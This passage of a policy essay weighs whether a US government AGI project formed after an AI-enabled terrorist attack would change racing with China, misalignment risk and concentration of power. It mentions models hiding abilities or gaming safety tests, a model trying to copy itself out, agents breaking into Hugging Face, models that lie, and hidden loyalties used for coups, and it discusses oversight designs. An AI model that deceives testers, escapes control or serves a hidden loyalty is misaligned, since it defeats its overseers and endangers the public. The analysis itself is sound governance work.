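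Suppose a Chinese rival is four months behind when the American project starts making progress ten times faster. Over the next four months, the project makes as much progress as it used to make in 40, while the rival only gets to where the project was when it sped up. The rival is now 40 months behind at the old pace. But if it then speeds up tenfold as well, it needs only four more months to reach the project's current level.

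The gap in capability therefore becomes enormous, but the project is still four months ahead. It becomes dominant only if it uses those months to do something its rival cannot undo, such as disabling the rival's data centers, or if its own research keeps getting faster.

To leave one leader in the world, a national project would also have to overcome rivals' nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear" form of dominance, in which a country might be able to destroy a rival's power grid and other infrastructure with a cyberweapon but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. Becoming the sole leader would require more, such as finding all the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the advance would have to be very sudden, because gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up or intervene. The political scientist James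 Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligence. Any new weapon would also have to be tested and produced, which AI may not speed up nearly as much as research.

AI had sped up AI research much less than tenfold by late 2026. According to a dashboard from Globaia, METR estimated in October that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or three times the earlier one. AI was mostly helping human researchers and could not yet make major advances on its own. If research doubled in speed, a four-month lead would be worth eight months of progress at the old rate, far too little to disarm a nuclear power.

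Whether anyone becomes dominant depends more on how fast AI can improve itself than on who owns the labs. If AI research becomes only a few times faster, a merged American project will very likely still have a Chinese rival. If it becomes ten or more times faster, the first organization to reach that speed might dominate, whether it is a government project or a private lab.

### Holding back, or building it together

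Katzke and Futerman think both governments would be better off agreeing not to build superintelligence. They compare this to a *trust dilemma*, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their illustration, both sides score 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0.

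With these scores, a government does better by holding back whenever the chance *p* that its rival is also holding back satisfies 10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9 (about 11%). But if losing a race were far worse than racing together, scoring −100 instead of 0, *p* would have to be above about 93%.

An attack would give Washington and Beijing a common enemy, but neither would know what the other was building in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would be ineffective because nobody could verify it. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centers that satellites can see. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which inspectors could not monitor by satellite.

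Allied governments could instead respond to an attack by building AGI together. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* gives a detailed plan, partly so that governments have one ready if some event suddenly changes political opinion. A mass-casualty attack would be such an event. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which many countries jointly ran communications satellites.

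The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the project's work. Half of the data centers would be in the United States, and leaders from every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would encrypt each model's parameters and split them among the founders so that no country could take a complete copy.

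The United States would give up some control in return for money, foreign researchers and a reliable supply of chips. The other countries would also have leverage over it. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that chipmakers need for their most advanced products. Forethought tentatively favors the plan but worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. It has become more hesitant, partly because it now thinks it more likely that AI-driven research will speed up progress only modestly.

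As a response to terrorism, a joint project would cover more countries than an American takeover, and the draft treaty requires that models be unable to help anyone carry out a catastrophic attack. But the project would not affect models that people have already downloaded. Negotiating and ratifying the treaty would also take time, so Washington would have to rely on emergency orders in the meantime.

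China could join the alliance by buying shares, but not as a founder. If it joined, it would have to accept limits on its own training runs. If it refused and trained frontier models anyway, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members, including access to their chips. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so the alliance might look to China much like an American project, and China would have many of the same reasons to race, spy and sabotage.

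## Would a single project make misaligned AI less likely?

Even if a merged American project failed to outpace China, it might be worth having if it were less likely than several competing labs to build a misaligned system. Merging the labs would end the race among them, but it would also leave one group of managers making all the important safety decisions, probably in secret and with competition from China in mind. Researchers disagree about which effect would be larger.

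### One project or several

The fullest comparison of one Western project with several is Davidson and Hadshar's research note for Forethought. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, since they treat Google DeepMind as effectively a US company. They define a single project as one where only one organization does *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so strict licensing of several labs would not count.

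| Issue | Effect of having one project | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western labs | Less racing | Whether regulation could reduce it anyway, and whether competition also makes labs safer |
| Racing with China | Unclear | Whether pooled computing power outweighs bureaucracy, and how much China speeds up |
| Security of model parameters | Unclear | How well the government could protect several labs, and whether one project would attract worse attacks |
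| Power concentration | More concentrated | How well markets and legal checks could limit the project, and how far power would concentrate without it |

Labs that fear losing customers to a competitor have a reason to skimp on safety testing, and a single project would remove that reason. The gain might be modest, because teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could restrain separate labs. Competition can also improve safety. Forethought points out that labs have an incentive to look for flaws in each other's systems, to publish safety research so that they look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

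The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead has time to stop and run tests once its systems become dangerous, so a merger that lengthened the American lead might make the project more careful later, but nobody knows whether a merger would lengthen it. Davidson and Hadshar also think that officials who had merged the labs to beat China would find it harder to justify slowing down at the critical moment, even with a longer lead.

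Security matters for misalignment because someone who steals a model can develop it further with less care. A merged project would be harder to steal from but also a more tempting target, and attackers might strike before its defenses were ready. The government could instead provide strong security to several labs, or require them to have it.

Davidson and Hadshar think merging the labs into a single project would make little difference to the risk of misaligned AI taking over. China would probably speed up and try harder to steal the models, and good regulation could deal with much of the racing among separate labs. Their best guess is that centralization would be bad overall because it would concentrate power, though they feel most strongly that nobody should be confident either way. They have seen no plan that would reliably restrain a project once it had become very powerful.

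They say they could be wrong if any of these things turned out to be true:

- The government can secure one project well enough, but not several.
- Regulation cannot stop dangerous racing among separate labs.
- A merger speeds up the United States more than China, perhaps because China lacks chips.
- Somebody finds a robust way for a single project to sell access to advanced AI and to prevent a coup.
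- AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end civilization, is dangerous enough to outweigh power concentration.
- A very good version of a single project becomes achievable, or the achievable versions of several projects are bad.
- Centralization is going to happen anyway.

The safety benefit of a single project depends heavily on how high the risk from misalignment is to begin with. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. If a merger cut the risk by a fifth, someone who started at 10% would see it fall by two percentage points, while someone who started at 50% would see it fall by ten and might accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange.

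### Bad apples and good apples

The note drew a long discussion on an online forum, where several people thought it undersold the case for a single project. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar compared building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws. If each draw has a probability *p* of producing a misaligned system and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one misaligned system after *n* draws is

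1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, the chance of disaster is 5% with one project, about 14% with three, and about 23% with five. The commenter also thinks attacking humanity is easier than defending it, so a misaligned system would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, even if the aligned one arrived a few months earlier.

But the draws are not independent. American labs use similar methods and hire one another's researchers, so a flaw that one lab missed might well escape the others too. In the extreme case where the labs would all fail or all succeed together, having three of them adds nothing to the 5%. A single project would also train many models, each of them another draw. The commenter's answer is that a single project could inspect each system closely and use the aligned ones for alignment research before building the next. The benefit then comes from patience between draws,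 so a merger helps only if the merged project is patient.

Davidson replied that "one good apple saves the bunch" is also plausible. One responsible lab might work out how to align powerful systems and share the method. It might also produce convincing evidence that standard training creates power-seeking systems, or show that careful development can be profitable, which would leave other labs without an excuse. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

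These views give very different results under the same formula. Suppose that each lab has a 40% chance of solving alignment, independently of the others. A single project then has a 40% chance of success. If one success can protect everybody, five labs are much better, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. But if one failure can ruin everybody, all five must succeed, and the chance of that is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

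Davidson thinks the good apple matters more at current capabilities and for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that might end the world. His critic doubted that companies would give their competitors a valuable alignment method, and later pointed out that several had released models that lied blatantly and that customers had used them anyway. Davidson agreed that this was some evidence against relying on the market, though he doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better. He had also become more worried about racing, and though he still thought two projects were probably better than one, he thought two were better than six. If he is right, the government might get most of the safety benefit by merging only some of the labs.

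### Why one project might be safer

Suppose a lab discovers that its new model hides some of its abilities during testing. If the lab pauses for three months to investigate, its competitors take its customers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A government project could set a single threshold for pausing, and no American competitor would profit when it paused.

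A single project would also be easier to stop from outside, because fewer people would have to agree. Barnett and Scher (2025) accept this point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, even though they consider a US national project extremely dangerous. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt to frontier development. They suggest that a national project could switch to building the technology needed to enforce such a halt if it found its own strategy too dangerous.

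Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development among its main aims, partly because a developer without competitors could pause for a few months when AI was advancing dangerously fast. But it also says that no single country should control superintelligence, which rules out a purely American project.

The government could also pause several labs at once if it already supervised them closely. The June order against Anthropic took two models off the market without merging any labs, but stopping training at every lab would require inspectors who knew what each one was doing.

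A single project would probably also be more secure. One forum commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. If thieves have a 50% chance of breaking into one central project, but only a 33% chance of breaking into each of three separate labs because they must divide their efforts, their chance of breaking into at least one lab is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Another commenter argued that several labs would be only as secure as the weakest of them. One of the two Forethought researchers replied that the government could probably provide very strong security to between two and five projects. Outsiders have little evidence about whether security agencies could do this.

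A merger might help by slowing everyone down. Several commenters expected government bureaucracy to delay progress, which would give alignment researchers more time. Forethought's side replied that an agency slow enough to delay dangerous work might also be bad at safety work, and that competent people with the right priorities would help more than a general delay.

### Why one project might be more dangerous

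If three labs use different methods to align their models, a flaw in one method may not affect the other labs' models. A single project whose leaders chose the wrong method might have nobody working on a better one. Forum commenters disagreed about whether something similar happened in fusion energy. One claimed that supporters of a single reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century, so researchers neglected designs that might have worked better. Another thought that fusion had mostly been waiting for better materials and electronics. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a single AI project reduce this risk by giving each line of alignment research its own team.

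Outsiders would also find it harder to catch the project's mistakes. Competing labs have the skill and the motive to expose each other's failures, and a classified project would probably publish much less. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR published a report on the agents' behavior. If the same thing happened inside a secret government project, officials might block a similar report.

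jhallard expects safety researchers to be among the first to quit a lab under government orders, so some of the people best able to notice a problem might already have left.

Barnett and Scher expect any AGI project to face pressure to move quickly, including from a military race. General Groves could repair plants the Manhattan Project built in haste, but a misaligned model could be much harder to fix, because it might behave well in every test and pursue its own goals only after people relied on it. Hastings-Woodhouse says that mistaken beliefs about rivals' progress made the Manhattan Project more willing to take risks, including a small risk that the first bomb test would ignite the atmosphere.

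All of this would be worse if the project's stated purpose were to race China. Barnett and Scher argue that noticing and solving safety problems both require moving slowly, so a racing project is likely to solve only the easiest ones. A single project would also depend on its leader far more than five labs depend on any one chief executive. One forum commenter thought the choice of leader would outweigh every benefit of centralization, and expected President Trump to appoint someone who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Another mentioned evidence that conservative lawmakers are fairly receptive to warnings about extinction.

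### Rules for a safer project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. Drawing on interviews with experts, she asks how to make such a project less dangerous if it happens, and proposes seven features:

1. **Ways to report danger.** Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the project scaled up its effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president and the project's leaders, through a system like the one US intelligence agencies use for critical threats. In its first year that system cut the delay in reaching the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.
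2. **Rules for pausing.** Any worried member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.
3. **A board with legal power.** Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts that could forbid the training of a larger model or its use inside the project. The physicists who advised on the use of the atomic bomb in 1945 had no such power.
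4. **Audits and risk estimates.** One team would check whether the project followed its own rules. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
5. **A geopolitics division.** It would track China's progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempted power grab within the project. It would be separate from the teams building AGI, since they would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.
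6. **Research on verification.** A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty, for example through controls built into AI chips.
7. **A plan for automated research.** The board would limit how much authority AI systems could have over AI research, and how far they could speed it up. If they made research 30 times faster, people might need to do 30 times as much checking.

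Before the project started a major training run, used a new model internally or gave it more permissions, its staff would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step was safe. The board could approve the step only by a supermajority.

Most of these rules would work for separate labs too. Congress could require safety cases from OpenAI and Anthropic and protect their whistleblowers without merging the companies, so the proposal is mainly an argument for better rules. Only the single pause threshold gets much of its value from the project having no domestic competitor.

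Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for systems much more capable than those of 2025. A project that obeyed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. If its leaders have promised the president a victory over China, they will have a strong incentive to weaken the rules instead. A government that creates a project within weeks of an attack also may not wait for Congress to set up the board.

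### What founders might learn from an attack

Barnett and Scher compare four broad futures and rate the dangers of each. "Loss of control" here means that misaligned AI takes power from humanity.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad outcome, such as global dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide halt, with the means to enforce it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
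| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals restrain each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The danger of misuse is rated high for private labs and low for a national project, while the danger of losing control is rated high for both. If these ratings are right, a government that took over the labs after a terrorist attack might largely solve the misuse problem that prompted the takeover, at least for the models it controlled, without solving misalignment. The ratings are the judgments of two people who think that superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control. The scale also has only three levels, so the danger of losing control could fall and still be rated high.

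The founders of a project created after a misuse catastrophe would have learned to fear bad users. They would probably hire counterterrorism officials and biologists, pay for vaccines, and judge the project by whether strangers could get dangerous help from its models. These measures would be sensible, but checks on customers would not stop a model from pursuing its own goals while doing research inside the project, even if it refused to help any terrorist. Such a model might even pass the project's safety tests because it had recognized that it was being tested.

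In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that any AI disaster humanity survives will almost certainly involve a fairly weak system, so people may not take it as a warning about superintelligence. They think that if such a disaster did lead governments to stop the race, it would probably be because people were already worried about superintelligence. By December 2026 quite a few people were, and OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face had given officials a public example of misalignment. So the founders of a project in 2027 would have less excuse for treating misuse as the only danger from AI.

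Many safeguards against misuse also help against misalignment. Security measures that keep thieves from copying a model also make it harder for the model to copy itself to an outside computer. Developers can use the same logs to spot a customer asking about pathogens and an agent doing something nobody requested. Vaccines save lives whether a terrorist or an AI system designed the virus. Barnett and Scher treat a misaligned system as a kind of insider threat, a problem security specialists already have some experience with. They also argue that the spread of powerful models makes losing control more likely, because more developers would have to agree to any pause.

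The attack might teach the project something about alignment. If the terrorists had used a jailbreak, the developers had failed to make their model refuse dangerous requests reliably. Barnett and Scher think such a failure would be evidence that developers will also fail to instill more complicated safety properties. An inquiry could investigate that wider problem or just fix the particular jailbreak. If the terrorists had used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, the inquiry would reveal much less about whether developers can build reliable safeguards.

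Security cannot replace work on a system's goals. It is effective only if guards can recognize and stop bad behavior, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than they are. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist the government had vetted and employed, and a model with broad permissions would be in a similar position of trust. The law that created the project could address part of this problem by requiring separate funding and staff for alignment, and board approval for each new internal use of a model as well as each public release.

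### To contain AI or to win with it

The urn calculation gives a rough estimate of how much extra risk from racing would cancel the safety benefit of a merger. Three independent labs with a 5% risk each have a combined risk of about 14%, so a single project would be safer unless racing almost tripled its risk from 5%. But if the three labs would all have failed together, their combined risk is only 5%, and any extra risk from racing would make the merged project more dangerous than the three labs. The break-even risk is presumably somewhere between 5% and 14%.

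A project's purpose affects which side of that line it ends up on, and two projects with identical staff, computers and models could end up on different sides. Suppose a project's newest model is four months ahead of China's best and, during a test, tries to copy itself to another computer. The safety team wants six months to find out why. If Congress founded the project to contain AI, its director can pause and say that the project is doing its job. If Congress founded it to win, the same pause would give up the lead, and the director would have to explain to the president why China was now ahead.

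A single project founded to contain AI would probably make a misaligned system less likely, because without domestic competitors it could go slowly. A project founded to beat a rival country might well make one more likely, because it would face a military rival instead of a commercial one and fewer outsiders would check its work. When a forum commenter raised this distinction, Davidson and Hadshar's side agreed that it mattered but thought a project to beat China was much more likely than one to make AI safe.

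A terrorist attack would make a project meant for containment more likely, especially if lone attackers had used an American company's closed model. But if a foreign state were behind the attack, the president would want weapons and speed. The usual explanation for why an attack would lead to a takeover is that the United States could not risk stopping AI development while China continued. A government that took over the labs for that reason would be racing China from the project's first day, which would also make containment harder.

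## How would a takeover after an attack affect the concentration of power?

If one government project built the country's only frontier models, and they were aligned and followed instructions exactly as intended, the few people giving those instructions might no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

### How a few people could seize control

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country: putting loyal AI workers in place of people who can refuse orders, building hidden loyalties into AI systems, and keeping the strongest systems to themselves.

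A coup normally needs many soldiers to leave their barracks and civil servants to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 50 people, each with a 90% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 agree is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If AI replaces all but three of them, the chance is 0.9^3, or about 73%. These figures exaggerate the difference because real plotters choose their accomplices and people copy one another, but loyal AI workers would still remove many chances for someone to refuse.

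As long as there are several labs, a president who wants AI workers that won't refuse his orders has to find a lab willing to build them. In a state-run project, he could appoint the people who decide what the models refuse to do. Some models on classified networks already refuse less than the public versions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, quotes Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI as saying that Anthropic's classified models had reduced safeguards or none, which left the terms of use as the main protection. Mulligan was defending OpenAI's own Pentagon contract at the time.

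A model with a *hidden loyalty* works normally for everyone while secretly serving one person. An army might rely on such a model for months before it turned on the commanders. The model could also pass its loyalty on to any successors it helped train. Merging the labs would leave fewer places to plant a hidden loyalty. But a loyalty planted in the only project would reach every agency that used its models, and no competing lab would have an equally capable model to help look for it.

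Exclusive access matters because a group with the only model that can plan a coup or write new cyberweapons could act before anyone else could respond. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies use their models internally, describes a hypothetical scenario in which a chief executive and a few trusted researchers have such access. A merger would make access more exclusive. Each leading lab now has competitors close behind. If the law banned everyone else in the country from training frontier models, outsiders would have only the models they had on the day of the merger, apart from any foreign open-weight models they could still download.

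One online commenter on *AI-enabled coups* adds that such a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take power, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the seizure and could not easily have people supervise them.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt objects to centralization even if nobody plans a coup. He thinks power corrupts mainly by freeing people from the social pressures that make them behave well. Most people depend on others and so have reasons to treat them decently, but the head of a project that could take over the world would need hardly anyone. The job would also attract people who want power. Even if the project used its power kindly, everyone else would live at its mercy, which he considers wrong in itself. He thinks having several projects would remove much of the worry if they did not collude. His case is deliberately one-sided, and he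 accepts that a single project might be the best option available.

Based on his argument, one could roughly judge how dangerous a project is by counting the people and organizations that could stop it by refusing to cooperate. In 2026, OpenAI needed investors, customers, cloud companies and its own staff. A state project with its own data centers, guaranteed funding and AI systems that did most of the research would need far fewer people.

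### What the attack would add

Congress and the president would design the project when people were frightened and unusually willing to trust the president. In Gallup's polls, approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% just before September 11 to 90% within two weeks. Only one senator voted against the Patriot Act. After an AI attack, Congress might well give a new project a broad mandate and a secret budget, and put off deciding who would inspect it.

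The president would probably also have emergency powers. *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An earlier edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the figure at 59%. Both figures are relative increases, so a 75% increase would raise a hypothetical 4% chance of eroding in a normal period to 7%.

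This does not prove that emergencies cause the damage, because leaders who want to dismantle a democracy are also more likely to declare an emergency. The 2019 estimate does account for other factors, such as economic development and inequality, according to Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be both a symptom of an illness and a danger to the patient.

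The average figure may overstate the danger because a massacre would be a genuine emergency, but leaders can abuse genuine emergencies too. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) think that governments use natural disasters as a pretext for gaining power, and found that basic rights suffer more where it is easier to declare an emergency. *Terrorism and emergency constitutions in the Muslim world*, a study of mostly autocratic countries, found that governments were more likely to increase repression after terrorist attacks if their constitutions gave them more discretion in emergencies.

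A US president can declare an emergency simply by signing a proclamation. If Congress votes to end the emergency, the president can veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 to preserve the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border.

Any damage to democracy would probably be gradual. The legal scholars Huq and Ginsburg (2018) distinguish a rapid collapse from a slow erosion of competitive elections, free speech and the rule of law. They think collapse is much less likely than erosion in the United States, but they call the danger of erosion "clear and present" and consider the constitutional safeguards against it weak. Temporary measures can also lead to permanent ones. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, emergency measures followed by a constitutional change ended the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir in India in 2018 and 2019.

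After an attack, officials would have good reasons to keep details of the attackers' methods secret and to search users' conversations for other plotters. The same powers would let them hide their own mistakes and watch their critics. Surveillance used to be limited by how many messages people could read, but the government could use a model to read all of them.

### From an emergency order to control of the evidence

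A president could gain this much control without anyone planning a coup. In the following invented case, officials have a plausible reason for almost every step.

1. **Day 1:** Terrorists release a pathogen that kills 3,000 people, after getting advice from a US lab's closed model. The president declares a national emergency and orders the lab to switch the model off.
2. **Week 2:** Intelligence agencies start searching every lab's records of conversations. The order that allows this is secret, as Bush's surveillance order was in October 2001.
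3. **Month 3:** Congress merges the labs into one project for two years. The project answers to the president, and only eight members of Congress may see its reports, a limit that the law already allows for some covert operations.
4. **Month 6:** The project classifies its research. Employees who describe it to reporters risk prison.
5. **Month 10:** The project's models take over much of the office work, including the analysis of surveillance records and the drafting of reports to Congress. Many of the people who used to do this work leave.
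6. **Month 15:** An inspector discovers that officials have searched the conversations of journalists and two senators. The president replaces him and cites a threat that he says he can't discuss.
7. **Month 22:** The law will soon expire. The White House tells the eight members that the project has prevented four attacks and that China is close behind. They cannot check either claim, because all the evidence comes from the project.

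By then the president controls the country's strongest AI and most of what anyone else can learn about it. He could still lose if Congress refused to renew the law, as it refused to extend federal control of the railroads, or if a court ruled for the senators. But judges and legislators would have to act on whatever information the executive gave them.

The step in month 10 has the least precedent. Bush's surveillance program depended on lawyers and officials who could object. In March 2004, senior Justice Department officials and FBI director Robert Mueller were ready to resign over its legality, and Bush changed part of the program. If obedient AI models had been doing those jobs, Bush would not have faced the threat of resignations.

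### Unelected companies and elected governments

Private labs already concentrate power, and nobody elected the people who run them. Senator Sanders objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" determine the future of AI (Sanders's office, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, believes that a democratically elected government should have authority over unelected companies (Semafor, *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*, 2026). The two met in June and agreed that the public should own shares in AI companies, but they did not agree on Sanders's 50% figure or on giving the public decision-making power (Cappelletti and Kim, *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting about the public ownership*, 2026).

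Their argument is strong. Anthropic's customers cannot remove its founders the way voters can remove a president. A court can order the government to return a company it has seized, as the Supreme Court did in 1952. Leaving AI with private labs also doesn't prevent a coup, since the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* runs a company. But Kahn quotes Altman as saying that he would be "terrified" if the government decided that mass domestic surveillance was acceptable.

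| | Abuse by a company | Abuse by a government |
|---|---|---|
| Likely aims | Profit, political influence, freedom from rules | Staying in office, watching or punishing opponents |
| Powers it already has | Money, models, users' data | Armed forces, police, secrecy laws |
| Who can stop it | Regulators, courts, competitors, customers | Courts, Congress, voters, officials who refuse |
| Why they might fail | The government may depend on the company | The government can hide the evidence |

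A company that tried to seize power would have to defeat the army or win it over, whereas a president already commands it. Governments can also use ordinary security powers against critics. In the 1960s the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. A Senate committee exposed much of this in 1975, so democratic oversight did work, but only seven years after his death.

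In 2026 the companies and the government each put some limits on the other. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and the government's June order took two of Anthropic's models off the market. Neither check was very effective, since the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI within hours of Anthropic's refusal and the June order did not explain the danger. A state-run project would remove even these checks, because no outside company could refuse the government's terms and officials would be regulating their own product.

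Kalash sees a conflict of interest in the government owning part of the company, and that conflict would be worse if the government also ran it. A government's worst abuses would therefore probably be more dangerous than a company's, at least while the company still needs the state's permission to operate. Forethought tentatively thinks centralization would do more harm than good because of the same concern about power.

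### Limits on the project

One way to limit the project is to let it train base models but not sell them or use them for most purposes. In a version from the forum discussion of Forethought's research note, the project would do pre-training, safety testing and the further training needed for its own research. More than five companies would adapt the models and sell access to them. The project could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its models for political lobbying, and the companies would still compete for customers.

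This plan deals with commercial power better than with the danger of a coup. The project would still have AI systems that do AI research, and its staff would see every new model first. The staff could plant a hidden loyalty in a model that survived any changes the companies made to it. The government could also punish a company by delaying its access to the next model, so the law would have to guarantee the companies equal terms.

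Congress could instead divide control of the project. The bill announced by Sanders's office is a possible model, although he designed it for public shareholdings. Under the bill, a seven-member commission would use its voting shares to block harmful decisions. The president would nominate the members from Congress's bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. A similar commission could hold a veto over the project's largest training runs. Allied governments could also share control, for example by each holding part of a model's encrypted parameters.

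Shared control is slow, and a president in a crisis may ignore it. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* found that 115 of 853 emergency declarations, about 13%, were unlawful. Autocratic governments broke their constitutions more often than democratic ones. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber had to approve them. Perhaps governments skip a procedure when it looks too difficult. If so, a commission with a few clear powers might restrain a president better than a long list of required approvals. Allies would be harder to ignore if they held something the project needed, such as part of the key to its models.

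Outside auditors could tell Congress what the project was doing, but they would need security clearances from the government they were auditing. Secrecy can also hinder outside review, as it did with the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI. Kahn reports that OpenAI published only part of the contract because government rules barred it from releasing the rest. Charlie Bullock, the lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, said that nobody could judge how firm the contract's limits were without seeing all of it. He also pointed out that the Pentagon can change its policies at any time. Congress should therefore choose the auditors, pay them and guarantee their access by law. The auditors would also need their own strong models, since they could miss a hidden loyalty if they relied on the project's models.

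An expiry date would force Congress or the president to reconsider the project. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* proposes a form of control by presidential order, under which independent directors would report to Congress on national security. The order could end after a year unless the directors identified security concerns that justified renewing it.

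But a frightened government will nearly always find a security concern. National emergencies already lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and for more than four decades presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can also change the expiry date. Bjørnskov and Voigt's book *State of Emergency* focuses on constitutions because governments can change ordinary laws quickly in an emergency, so those laws don't really bind them. A constitutional amendment would be stronger, but 38 states would have to ratify it. A more practical rule would end the project's funding, and so close the project, unless both chambers voted to continue it.

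Whistleblowers may be the only people who can reveal that an official report is false. Hastings-Woodhouse wants urgent warnings about a dangerous model to go straight to the president, but employees would also need a protected route to Congress and the courts in case the president is the danger. Even then, many would stay silent if they thought prosecutors might treat their disclosure as a crime. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Congress ended two years later. By then he was living in Russia and faced charges under the Espionage Act. As AI took over the project's work, fewer employees would know enough to report anything.

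### Could the project ignore its limits?

All of these safeguards assume that the project can't ignore them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which AI improves very rapidly and the first project to build AGI could then determine what happens next in the world. The project might give power back to others, but "that would be the project's choice." A court order would have little effect on an organization that controlled the army's weapons and did not need outside funding.

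The project would not have that much power at first. It would need chips, electricity, staff and congressional funding, and outsiders could enforce the rules by withholding them. Congress could put the data centers under a separate agency with authority to cut off their electricity. It could also give courts, auditors and its own staff each new model on the day the president's staff got it, so that nobody had exclusive access for long. Several outside teams could check that the models refused to help anyone seize power illegally. These safeguards would have to be in place before the project became hard to stop, but in the months after an attack Congress would probably be more concerned with the next attack.

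The faster AI progressed, the less time these controls would have to work. If AI research became ten times faster, a decade of progress at the old rate would take place between yearly renewal votes. Congress could instead require a new vote each time the project planned to train a much more capable model. Reviews would then keep pace with the technology, provided Congress had its own way to find out when a training run was about to start.

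## How would the weight of each risk change?

A merger of the labs might make a disaster from misaligned AI less likely and a seizure of power more likely. How much the possibility of an attack changes these two risks depends on how likely an attack is, how likely it is to cause a merger, and how much a merger would change each risk. There is some evidence about the chance of an attack and there are a few forecasts of a government takeover, but estimates of a merger's effect on the two risks are almost entirely judgment.

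### How likely is an attack?

The best experiment on AI and biology gave a fairly reassuring result, though the models it tested are now more than a year old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a lab in the summer of 2025 to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety filters switched off.

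AI made no measurable difference to the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

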